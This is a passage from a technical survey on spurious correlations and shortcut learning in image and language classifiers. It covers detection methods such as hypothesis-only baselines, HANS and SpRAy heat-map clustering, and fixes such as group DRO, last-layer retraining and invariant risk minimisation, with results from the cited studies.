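Some later medical work checks the data before anyone builds a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called "detectives", that each recognise one suspected shortcut, such as the sharpness of an image. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative cases in a dataset, the shortcut is present. The method detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain shortcuts for which nobody had built a detective. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*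 (2025) presents free software that screens large collections and suggests images for people to review.

### Withholding the part that should matter

If a model can predict the label without a part of the input that the task should require, the rest of the input must contain clues to the label. In natural language inference, the label describes how two sentences are related, so the second sentence alone should reveal little about it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the second sentences only. On SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, it classified 67.0 per cent of the test examples correctly, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which draws on more kinds of text, it classified 53.9 per cent correctly, compared with 35.4 per cent for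 the most common label.

The clues came from how people wrote the examples. Crowd workers received a first sentence and had to write one sentence that followed from it, one that might be true and one that was false. Many apparently found quick ways to do this, such as contradicting a sentence by writing "nobody" or saying that someone was asleep. "Cat" also indicated a contradiction, probably because many of the first sentences described photographs of dogs. To write something that might be true, workers often added a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example had puppies running "to catch a stick".

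Other datasets had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which models that used only the second sentence did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

This kind of test shows that the data contain a shortcut, but it does not show whether a model trained on both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which their one-sentence classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4 per cent on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. This suggests that the full models relied on the same clues as the one-sentence classifier, although some of the hard examples may be difficult for other reasons.

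*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) checked this more directly by removing the first sentence of each pair when testing models trained on both. BERT and two similar models scored about 35 per cent on MultiNLI, no better than always predicting the most common label, and the paper treats this as a sign that they had not used the clues. That conclusion is too strong, because the models were never trained on single sentences, and a model might use "nobody" as a clue only when there is another sentence to compare it with.

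In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran both kinds of test on image backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and removed the objects from some of the photographs. Networks trained only on the backgrounds classified roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

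To find out whether ordinary networks use this information, Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a random class. They edited both sets of images the same way, so traces of the editing could not explain a difference between them. Backgrounds from a random class lowered accuracy by 13 to 22 percentage points for networks trained on the nine classes, and by 6 to 14 for networks trained on all of ImageNet. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead. This last figure is a worst case, since an object counted even if only one of many backgrounds had this effect. The numbers are also dated, and even at the time, more accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds.

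Researchers had to decide in advance which part of the input should be insufficient to predict the label, and they needed a way to separate it from the rest. Separating two sentences is easy. For the photographs, Xiao and colleagues used boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects and software that traces outlines. A blur or colour change across the whole image would be much harder to isolate.

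### Constructed counterexamples

Researchers who suspect that a model uses a particular rule can write examples on which that rule gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that language models judged that one sentence implied another whenever it contained all the other's words. The rule works for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". It fails if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but doesn't imply the second sentence.

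The training data did little to discourage this rule. In MultiNLI, 2,158 examples supported it and 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the first sentence but not the second, so a model could classify them correctly with an extra rule about negation and still ignore word order.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It tests for the word rule and two narrower versions. One infers any run of consecutive words from a sentence that contains it, and the other infers any complete clause. The clause rule would wrongly infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Each rule gives the right answer for half of its examples and the wrong answer for the rest.

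They tested four models, including BERT, then one of the best. BERT scored about 84 per cent on the ordinary MultiNLI test. All four models were almost always right on the HANS examples that agreed with the rules, but they mostly scored below 10 per cent on the others, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. BERT got none right when the two sentences differed only in who did what to whom, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

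Scores far below chance are strong evidence that a model is using a wrong rule, because random answers would be right about half the time. McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the examples were too hard. Online workers scored 77 per cent on the examples that contradicted the rules and 75 per cent on those that agreed with them, so their mistakes did not follow the models' pattern. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent.

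BERT's failure could have come from its design or from its training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentence pairs of the same kinds as those in HANS to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS, which suggests that the data was the cause. But BERT did not always do well on kinds of sentence that the researchers had left out. When the additions included passive sentences that broke the word rule but none that obeyed it, BERT got every passive example that obeyed the rule wrong. It may have replaced one shortcut with another, "passive sentences never imply the second sentence".

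BERT is an old model, and its scores don't show how current models perform. The method still works for any model, since it needs only the outputs. But someone has to describe the suspected rule precisely enough to write examples against it, and those examples test only for that rule, so a model that passes HANS may still label any sentence pair containing "nobody" a contradiction.

### Heat maps and how to sort them

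A heat map can reveal a feature that nobody suspected, as it did with the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) named the problem after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Its heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output score back through the layers. The method divides each unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit's share is 8 and two earlier units contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 6 and 2. At the end, every pixel has a share, and the pixels' shares add up to the output score.

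Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers that both recognised horses well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The maps for a deep network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Removing the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction of "horse", and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags.

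Nobody can inspect thousands of heat maps carefully, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with a clustering algorithm, which also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues.
4. Look for a large jump between neighbouring eigenvalues, which indicates clearly separate groups, and show those groups to a person.

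For the older classifier's horses, SpRAy found four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, one on the tag in upright photographs, and one on the tag in wide photographs. SpRAy also showed that the deep network had learned to use the borders that the software added to make photographs square, as the network required. Around aeroplanes, these borders were mostly plain blue. Changing how the software filled them strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing that the network used the borders.

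Nobody has to suspect a feature before using SpRAy, but a person still has to judge the groups it finds. The tag is plainly irrelevant to whether a picture shows a horse. Hurdles are less clear, because they are a useful clue in sports photographs but a misleading one in a field. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tried to use SpRAy's clusters as group labels and found that the method performed poorly with complex features and very small groups, both of which are common in medical data.

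### Features that nobody suspects

Researchers found the horse tag with heat maps, but such successes do not show how often heat maps miss a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods on networks with known faults. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the feature to images from other classes made it assign more than 85 per cent of them to the marked class, and as normal only if the figure was below 10 per cent.

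They tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heat maps. The second, TCAV, measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user defines in advance, such as "hospital tag". The third uses influence functions to rank the training images by how much each affected a particular prediction.

Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked at images that contained it, but they were unreliable for the blurred background even under those conditions. They also highlighted the tag in networks that did not use it. Confirming that a model depends on a highlighted region therefore requires further checks, such as DeGrave and colleagues' marker swaps.

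The problem is harder when the designer does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps from faulty and normal networks on clean images, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem to the designer. Their results are less clear-cut. On the hand X-rays, three of the four heat-map methods had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which the paper's own guideline counts as weak. The maps did differ, although a difference would not necessarily point to a tag that is absent from the images.

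An experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, provides better evidence. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants who had no warning about spurious features gave a faulty network a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the network. When the researchers warned participants about spurious features, only TCAV lowered the median to 2.

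Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information that people fail to see. For each planted feature, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal image networks. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation alone which kind of network it came from, and tested it on networks it had not seen. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Given heat maps, the classifier was right 80 per cent of the time for a small square in the corner, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for random noise over the whole image. Given influential training images, it was right 89, 88 and 80 per cent of the time.

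These results show that an explanation can contain traces of a fault that people fail to spot. They do not yet give designers a way to find unknown features, because the classifier learned from 140 networks whose faults Cardozo and colleagues had planted and labelled. A designer usually has one network and no list of its faults.

### Texture or shape?

Researchers who know which features they want to compare can still get different answers from different tests. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly labelled this image a cat, while standard image networks mostly labelled it an elephant. This result became the usual evidence that such networks rely more on texture than on shape.

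In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert and colleagues dispute the conclusion that these networks favour texture. They argue that making a network choose between conflicting features is a poor way to measure how much it relies on each, so they suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured the effect on accuracy. By this test, the networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning the edges and outlines of small parts of an object.

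The two tests can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model adds up evidence from texture and shape, with weights of 1.1 and 1, and both features always indicate the right answer in ordinary photographs. The model follows texture whenever the two conflict, so the first test would find a complete texture bias. But removing either feature alone would not reduce accuracy, because the other would still give the right answer.

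Which result matters depends on how the designers expect the inputs to change. If the model will have to classify line drawings, which lack texture, they need to know how well it does without texture. If the inputs will include toy elephants covered in tiger-print fabric, they need to know whether the model relies more on shape or texture when the two conflict.

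## Fixes that use group labels, and attempts to do without them

Designers who know that a network relies on the background can record the background of every training image and use those records in training. The background and the target together define each image's group label, such as "waterbird on land". Group labels give the learner a lot of information, but someone has to identify the spurious feature and then look for it in thousands of images, so researchers have tried to get the same benefit with fewer labels or none.

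### Balancing the groups

If every training image has a group label, the simplest fix is to make the groups count equally. Subsampling discards images until every group is the size of the smallest one. In Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images, in which the background no longer helps predict the bird. Reweighting keeps all the images but weights each image's loss in inverse proportion to the size of its group. An image of a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as one of a landbird on land (3,498 / 56).

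Groups that count equally can still end up with unequal accuracy, because some are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, targets the worst group directly. It looks for the model f with the lowest value of

largest group loss = maximum over groups g of (average loss of f on group g)

A model's average loss on any mixture of the groups cannot exceed its loss on the worst group. Keeping the worst-group loss low therefore keeps the average loss low for any mixture that occurs in use, as long as the designers have chosen the right groups.

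Finding the worst group exactly would mean going through the whole dataset before every step. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight q for each group. The weights start equal and always add up to 1. Each training step has three parts:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's q by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
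3. Take a step of gradient descent on the example, with its size multiplied by the group's q.

Suppose that η is 0.1 and the loss is 2 for waterbirds on land but 0.1 for each of the other three groups. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates per group would raise the weight of waterbirds on land from 0.25 to about 0.69. In practice the network improves on that group, and the weights stop shifting towards it once its loss has fallen to the level of the others. An older algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

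With both methods tuned, reweighting came close to group DRO on images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7 per cent with ordinary training, 88.0 with reweighting and 91.4 with group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8, 83.3 and 88.9. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, where the spurious feature was negation, reweighting scored 64.8 per cent, slightly below ordinary training, and group DRO scored 77.7. Reweighting had apparently overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the rest.

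Better weights might not have solved this. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, some set of weights gives the group DRO solution, but finding it is as hard as running group DRO. Neural network losses are not convex. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights gives 1.0.

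### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

With standard settings, group DRO can fail completely, for the same reason that reweighting has little effect on a large network. Once the network has memorised the exceptions, training loss is close to zero even for the group with the highest loss, so group DRO has almost nothing to reduce.

Sagawa and colleagues avoided the problem with strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They increased the usual penalty on large weights 10,000-fold for Waterbirds and 1,000-fold for CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

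| Dataset and penalty | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |

Under ordinary training, the strong penalty lowered accuracy on the worst group. A network that cannot fit all the training data has to lose accuracy somewhere, and losing it on the smallest group lowers average accuracy the least. Group DRO prevents this trade-off. The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so good results on a small group in training mostly carry over to new images.

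Stopping training early works in a similar way. After a single pass through Waterbirds, group DRO reached 86.0 per cent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 6.7 per cent for ordinary training. For BERT on MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest Waterbirds group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training images in the group and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the small group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

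### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed replacing this layer and leaving the others alone, a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, spurious correlation and all.
2. Take held-out images with equal numbers from each group, run them through the earlier layers and record the features.
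3. Fit a new last layer to those features with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

To make the result more stable, the method repeats step 3 on ten random balanced subsets and averages the weights. It needs far fewer labels than group DRO. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a balanced subset contains at most 532, about a ninth the size of the training set.

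Izmailov and colleagues used DFR to investigate what networks had learned. On Waterbirds, an ordinarily trained network had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8 per cent, and retraining its last layer raised this to 91.1. A network trained with group DRO started at 90.6 per cent and scored 90.0 after the same retraining. On all six image and text datasets they tried, the methods designed to protect small groups were at most one or two points better than ordinary training after every network's last layer was retrained.

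A new last layer can only use features that the earlier layers compute. The ordinary network must therefore have computed the bird features it needed but given them too little weight. Group DRO seems to work mainly by correcting those weights, and heavy regularisation may work the same way. On CelebA, networks trained with no penalty on large weights had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest after it.

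These results seem to conflict with Shah and colleagues' experiments, in which networks ignored the complex features. Pretraining probably explains part of the difference. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet but not trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer, and got 88.2 per cent accuracy on the worst group. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised this to 92.9 per cent. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, scored 94.0 per cent without Waterbirds training and 94.3 with it. The features used on Waterbirds therefore come mostly from pretraining, so results on this dataset are weak evidence about what ordinary training learns from biased data. CelebA gives somewhat better evidence, because training on it improved the features of every network they tested.

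Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets. For spurious correlations, rebalancing the data used to train the last layer helped considerably, while rebalancing it for the earlier layers made almost no difference. When the main problem was that some kinds of input were rare, rebalancing helped only for the earlier layers. Neither approach worked when the test data contained kinds of input missing from training.

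Recent work still uses the idea that a network's learned features are often good enough. *HSFM* (2026), for example, describes a method that freezes the earlier layers and changes only how the network uses their features.

### Guessing the groups from mistakes

DFR still requires someone to label the background in a few hundred images. Several methods are meant to avoid this labeling by estimating which training images are exceptions to the spurious correlation. Most rely on the observation that networks learn the shortcut early and get the exceptions wrong.

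Just Train Twice (JTT), as Delzer and Bender describe it, trains a weak first network, treats the images it misclassifies as stand-ins for the small groups, and gives those images more weight when training the final network. If the first network used only the background, its mistakes on Waterbirds would be exactly the 240 training images whose background doesn't match the bird. But a fully trained network makes no mistakes on the training images, so the method depends on stopping the first network's training at the right time.

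Learning from failure (LfF) trains two networks side by side. The loss for the first one favours examples it already finds easy, which encourages it to follow the shortcut. The second network gives each example the weight

weight = first network's loss / (first network's loss + second network's loss)

If an image of a waterbird in a forest has a loss of 3 in the first network and 1 in the second, its weight is 0.75. An ordinary image with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.09.

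Both methods assume that the network making the mistakes relies on the spurious feature. If it relies on the core feature instead, its mistakes will be on blurred birds or wrongly labelled images, and giving those extra weight does not remove a shortcut. For example, LfF did worse than ordinary training on Lin and colleagues' colour process.

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such signals identify exceptions. A coreset is a small part of a training set, chosen so that a model trained on it does almost as well as one trained on the whole set. Researchers usually choose one by scoring each example's difficulty. One score, EL2N, measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the right answer. Another counts how often the network learns an example and then forgets it.

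EL2N was clearly better than chance at picking out exceptions on all five datasets in the main comparison. The forgetting score was less consistent. Its average precision, which is higher when exceptions rank nearer the top, was 23.9 per cent on Waterbirds, against 4.7 for a random ranking, and 35.9 per cent against 30.4 on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors. Scores that use a pretrained network to measure how unusual an image is were close to chance on the more realistic datasets.

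Dharmasiri and colleagues then trained networks on 40 per cent of each dataset, chosen in different ways. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with difficulty measured by EL2N.

| Images kept | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 58.9 |
| Equal numbers per group, as far as possible | 83.3 | 71.1 |
| Hardest | 74.6 | 38.3 |
| Easiest | 30.2 | 79.0 |

Keeping the hardest images works well on Waterbirds but badly on CelebA, where keeping the easiest images works better than even using the balanced set. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, because mislabelled images also get high difficulty scores, and Delzer and Bender point out that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate. Discarding easy images because it worked on Waterbirds could therefore make a model trained on another dataset much worse.

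Identifying the groups correctly would not fully solve this problem. In another experiment, Dharmasiri and colleagues used the true group labels to build very small training sets with the same number of images from each group, and varied only which images they chose. Training on the hardest images from each group gave worst-group accuracy no higher than training on random images from the same groups, and often lower. Methods that look for exceptions among a network's mistakes tend to find these hard images first.

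Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tries to identify exceptions after training has finished, when the loss no longer distinguishes them from other examples. The idea is that the network classifies ordinary images by a shared rule but fits each exception through details of that particular image, which makes those predictions fragile. Kumar therefore applies a fixed disturbance to every training image and records which predictions flip. Predictions for exceptions flip far more often. Using the flips to guess which images are exceptions, and rebalancing the training data accordingly, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent using the true group labels. The method needs no group labels at any stage and no choice of early-stopping point, but it assumes that the shared rule is the one the designers want to remove.

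### The labels hidden in the validation set

JTT and LfF are often described as working without group labels, which usually means only that they don't use them in training. Both methods have settings to choose, such as how long to train JTT's first network and how much extra weight to give its mistakes. Researchers have usually picked the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set that has group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) accordingly lists JTT with DFR among the methods supervised by validation groups.

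Yang and colleagues tested methods with and without group labels. The table gives their worst-group accuracies in per cent. In the "labels" columns, every method could use group labels wherever it needed them, and the researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, so these figures are a best case. In the "none" columns, no group labels were available for training or for choosing settings, so methods that need groups treated each class as a group.

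| Method | What it uses group labels for | Waterbirds, labels | Waterbirds, none | CelebA, labels | CelebA, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Settings | 69.1 | 69.1 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| Reweighting | Training and settings | 86.9 | 71.9 | 89.7 | 69.6 |
| Group DRO | Training and settings | 78.6 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 68.3 |
| DFR | Last layer and settings | 91.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 | 73.7 |
| JTT | Settings | 72.0 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 48.3 |
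| LfF | Settings | 75.2 | 75.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |

On CelebA, reweighting and group DRO scored about 20 points higher with group labels than without. JTT and LfF, the two methods designed to train without group labels, both did worse than ordinary training when the labels were unavailable, and LfF did worse than ordinary training even with them. These comparisons depend on tuning, since Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings per method. They got 78.6 per cent for group DRO on Waterbirds, well below the 91.4 per cent that Sagawa and colleagues reported, perhaps because group DRO is so sensitive to regularisation.

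Without group labels, DFR lost only two points on Waterbirds, probably because of the validation images on which it normally retrains the last layer. In the Waterbirds validation set, the background does not depend on the type of bird, so balancing the two types of bird also balances the groups. The images therefore supply the information that the missing labels would have given. CelebA's validation set keeps the original correlation, and DFR lost almost 17 points there.

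Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst class, which requires only the target labels, is a fairly good substitute for group labels when choosing settings. On six datasets, they used different measures to decide when to stop training and compared the results with the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lowered it by 1.8 points, though the drop on CelebA was 5.0 points.

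CelebA also shows why this works. Men make up about 6 per cent of the blond people but less than 1 per cent of all the training images. A network that misclassified every blond man would lose about six points of accuracy on the blond class but less than one point of average accuracy. Class accuracy would be less useful for a small group in a very large class, because misclassifying the whole group would hardly change it.

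Raising worst-group accuracy can also lower precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. On CelebA, group DRO with group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6 to 89.0 per cent, but the lowest precision for any class fell from 76.4 to 61.5 per cent. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off repeatedly and call it alarming in medical diagnosis, where low precision can mean many false positives.

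### Benchmarks that disagree

All of these comparisons depend on the datasets being good tests of how well a method handles spurious correlations. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) checked this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, starting with results published by Yang and colleagues. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings. Even the rankings of methods on Waterbirds and CelebA were only somewhat similar.

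Bell and colleagues set three conditions for a useful benchmark:

- Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
- The benchmark should agree most closely with other benchmarks in which the spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty.

To measure that difficulty, they train the same kind of network twice, once in the ordinary way and once with the groups reweighted. They then compare how probable each network makes the correct answers in the worst test group:

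K = log (probability under the reweighted network / probability under the ordinary network)

K is high when discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. It was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. The values hardly changed when Bell and colleagues used group DRO instead of reweighting. They also built a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and its K was also 1.32.

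NICO++ is evidently hard for reasons other than a spurious correlation, so there is no reason to expect the same methods to do best on it as on Waterbirds. MultiNLI failed the third condition. A benchmark based on Xiao and colleagues' photographs failed all three, partly because ordinary training did about equally well on all its groups. Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because outside annotators decided which of two genders to assign each person.

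The most consistent methods across the benchmarks were reweighting, resampling, group DRO and a version of last-layer retraining. For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K and choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best result of three selection strategies on five of eight datasets, usually by a small margin. On MetaShift, it picked a method that scored 72.3 per cent, while another strategy picked one that scored 80.0. Calculating K also requires group labels, so designers who lack them cannot use this strategy.

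### Very few images, and guessed labels

Most of these experiments had at least 56 training images and well over a hundred validation images in the smallest group. Delzer and Bender tried conditions closer to those of a small medical study. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with only eight in each small group, and 200 validation images, with only two in each small group. They trained networks from scratch and then tried to correct them.

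DFR helped little even with the true group labels. In the Squares dataset, the task is to classify a small square as bright or dark, and background brightness is the spurious feature. When two of the four groups were rare, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8 to 4.8 per cent, while group DRO raised it to 50.3. On a CelebA task with blond hair as the target and gender as the spurious feature, neither method changed worst-group accuracy by more than three points.

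This test did not show DFR at its best, because Delzer and Bender gave every method the same data and so retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen. In most cases the network already classified all of these images correctly, which left almost no loss to learn from. On photographs of ovarian follicles, the network still made mistakes on the 93 training images in the smallest group, and DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1 to 70.8 per cent.

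Delzer and Bender also replaced the true group labels with labels derived from SpRAy's clusters of heat maps. These labels were nearly perfect for Squares, but Delzer and Bender could not get usable ones for the hair-colour task. Another task used portraits of smiling and unsmiling people with a watermark whose opacity was the spurious feature. Only six of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. Finding the clusters also took extensive tuning and visual inspection, so someone who did not already know the spurious feature might not have recognised them.

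Yet on the watermarked portraits, group DRO reached 40.8 per cent accuracy on the worst group with the flawed labels and only 4.8 per cent with the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to the validation sets. When a small group has only two images, its measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, which is too coarse for choosing between settings.

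## Fixes that compare several training environments

Someone has to know which feature is spurious to write group labels, but not to record where each example came from, which hospitals often do anyway. A learner can use this record to compare environments. If 80 per cent of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90 per cent of those in another, the link between cows and grass depends on the source, while cows have much the same shape in both. Designers hope that the features with a stable relation to the target are the ones they want the model to use.

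The cow example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019). They object that the standard practice of pooling and shuffling data destroys information about how the data differ between environments. The compilers of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike. This also hid which properties of a digit stay the same from one writer to the next.

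### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) treats a model as two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Write Rₑ for the average loss in environment e. IRM looks for the Φ and w that minimise

R₁(w applied to Φ) + R₂(w applied to Φ) + …

on the condition that, in every environment, no other classifier using the same Φ has a lower loss than w.

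The objective has two levels, because checking the condition means solving a separate training problem in each environment. If Φ includes the grass, the best classifier for the second country would give grass more weight than the best classifier for the first, so no single w could be best in both. With the usual losses, the condition means that examples with the same value of Φ have the same average label in every environment.

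Solving one training problem inside another is difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. In this practical version, Φ is the whole network and outputs a score, and the classifier only multiplies that score by a number w, which stays at 1. Training minimises the sum, over the environments, of

Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (rate of change of Rₑ(w × Φ) with w, at w = 1)²

The rate is zero if making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

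In the shape process that Lin and colleagues used, colour matches the label 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other, while shape matches it 75 per cent of the time in both. A model that uses only colour, fitted to the pooled data, predicts with 85 per cent confidence, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. With the logistic loss, its two rates are +0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to 0.015. A model that uses only shape, with 75 per cent confidence, has rates of zero. But its total loss is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour model, so λ has to exceed about 19 for the shape model to have the lower objective. A model that gives every image a score of zero also has no penalty, but its loss is even higher.

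These percentages come from Coloured MNIST, the benchmark on which Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped 25 per cent of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green to match its label, but reversed the colour in 20 per cent of the images in the first training environment, 10 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the test environment.

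| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

IRM closed most of the gap without the designer specifying that colour was the spurious feature. It also lost almost 17 points of training accuracy, so a designer who judged it by an ordinary test set would have rejected it. The experiment favoured IRM in one respect, because it had a single planted spurious feature and the two environments differed only in that feature.

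### What the environments have to expose

Whether two environments are enough depends on how they differ. Consider a core feature and a spurious feature, where

target = core + noise

spurious = s × target + noise

The core feature and both noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The strength s can vary between environments. The table gives the best weights for predicting the target.

| Features used | Best weights when s = 1 | Best weights when s = 2 |
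|---|---|---|
| Core only | 1 | 1 |
| Spurious only | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Core and spurious | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.4 |

If one environment has s = 1 and the other has s = 2, only the core feature keeps the same best weight in both, so comparing them reveals which feature is spurious. If s = 1 in both, the second environment adds data but no information about which feature to avoid. Every row is stable, and the rule that uses both features has a mean squared error of 0.5, against 1 for the core feature alone. A learner that selects for accuracy and stability will therefore use both features. In a new environment with s = −1, that rule's error rises to 3.5, while the core rule's stays at 1.

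With two spurious features, two environments may not be enough to rule them out, even when the strengths of both features change. Suppose their strengths are 1 and 0 in the first environment, and 2 and 1 in the second. The first spurious feature minus the second then equals the target plus noise in both environments. Adding this difference to the core feature reduces the error from 1 to 0.67 in each, so the difference looks stable and useful. A third environment with strengths of 1 and 1 would show that it is unreliable, because there the difference is pure noise.

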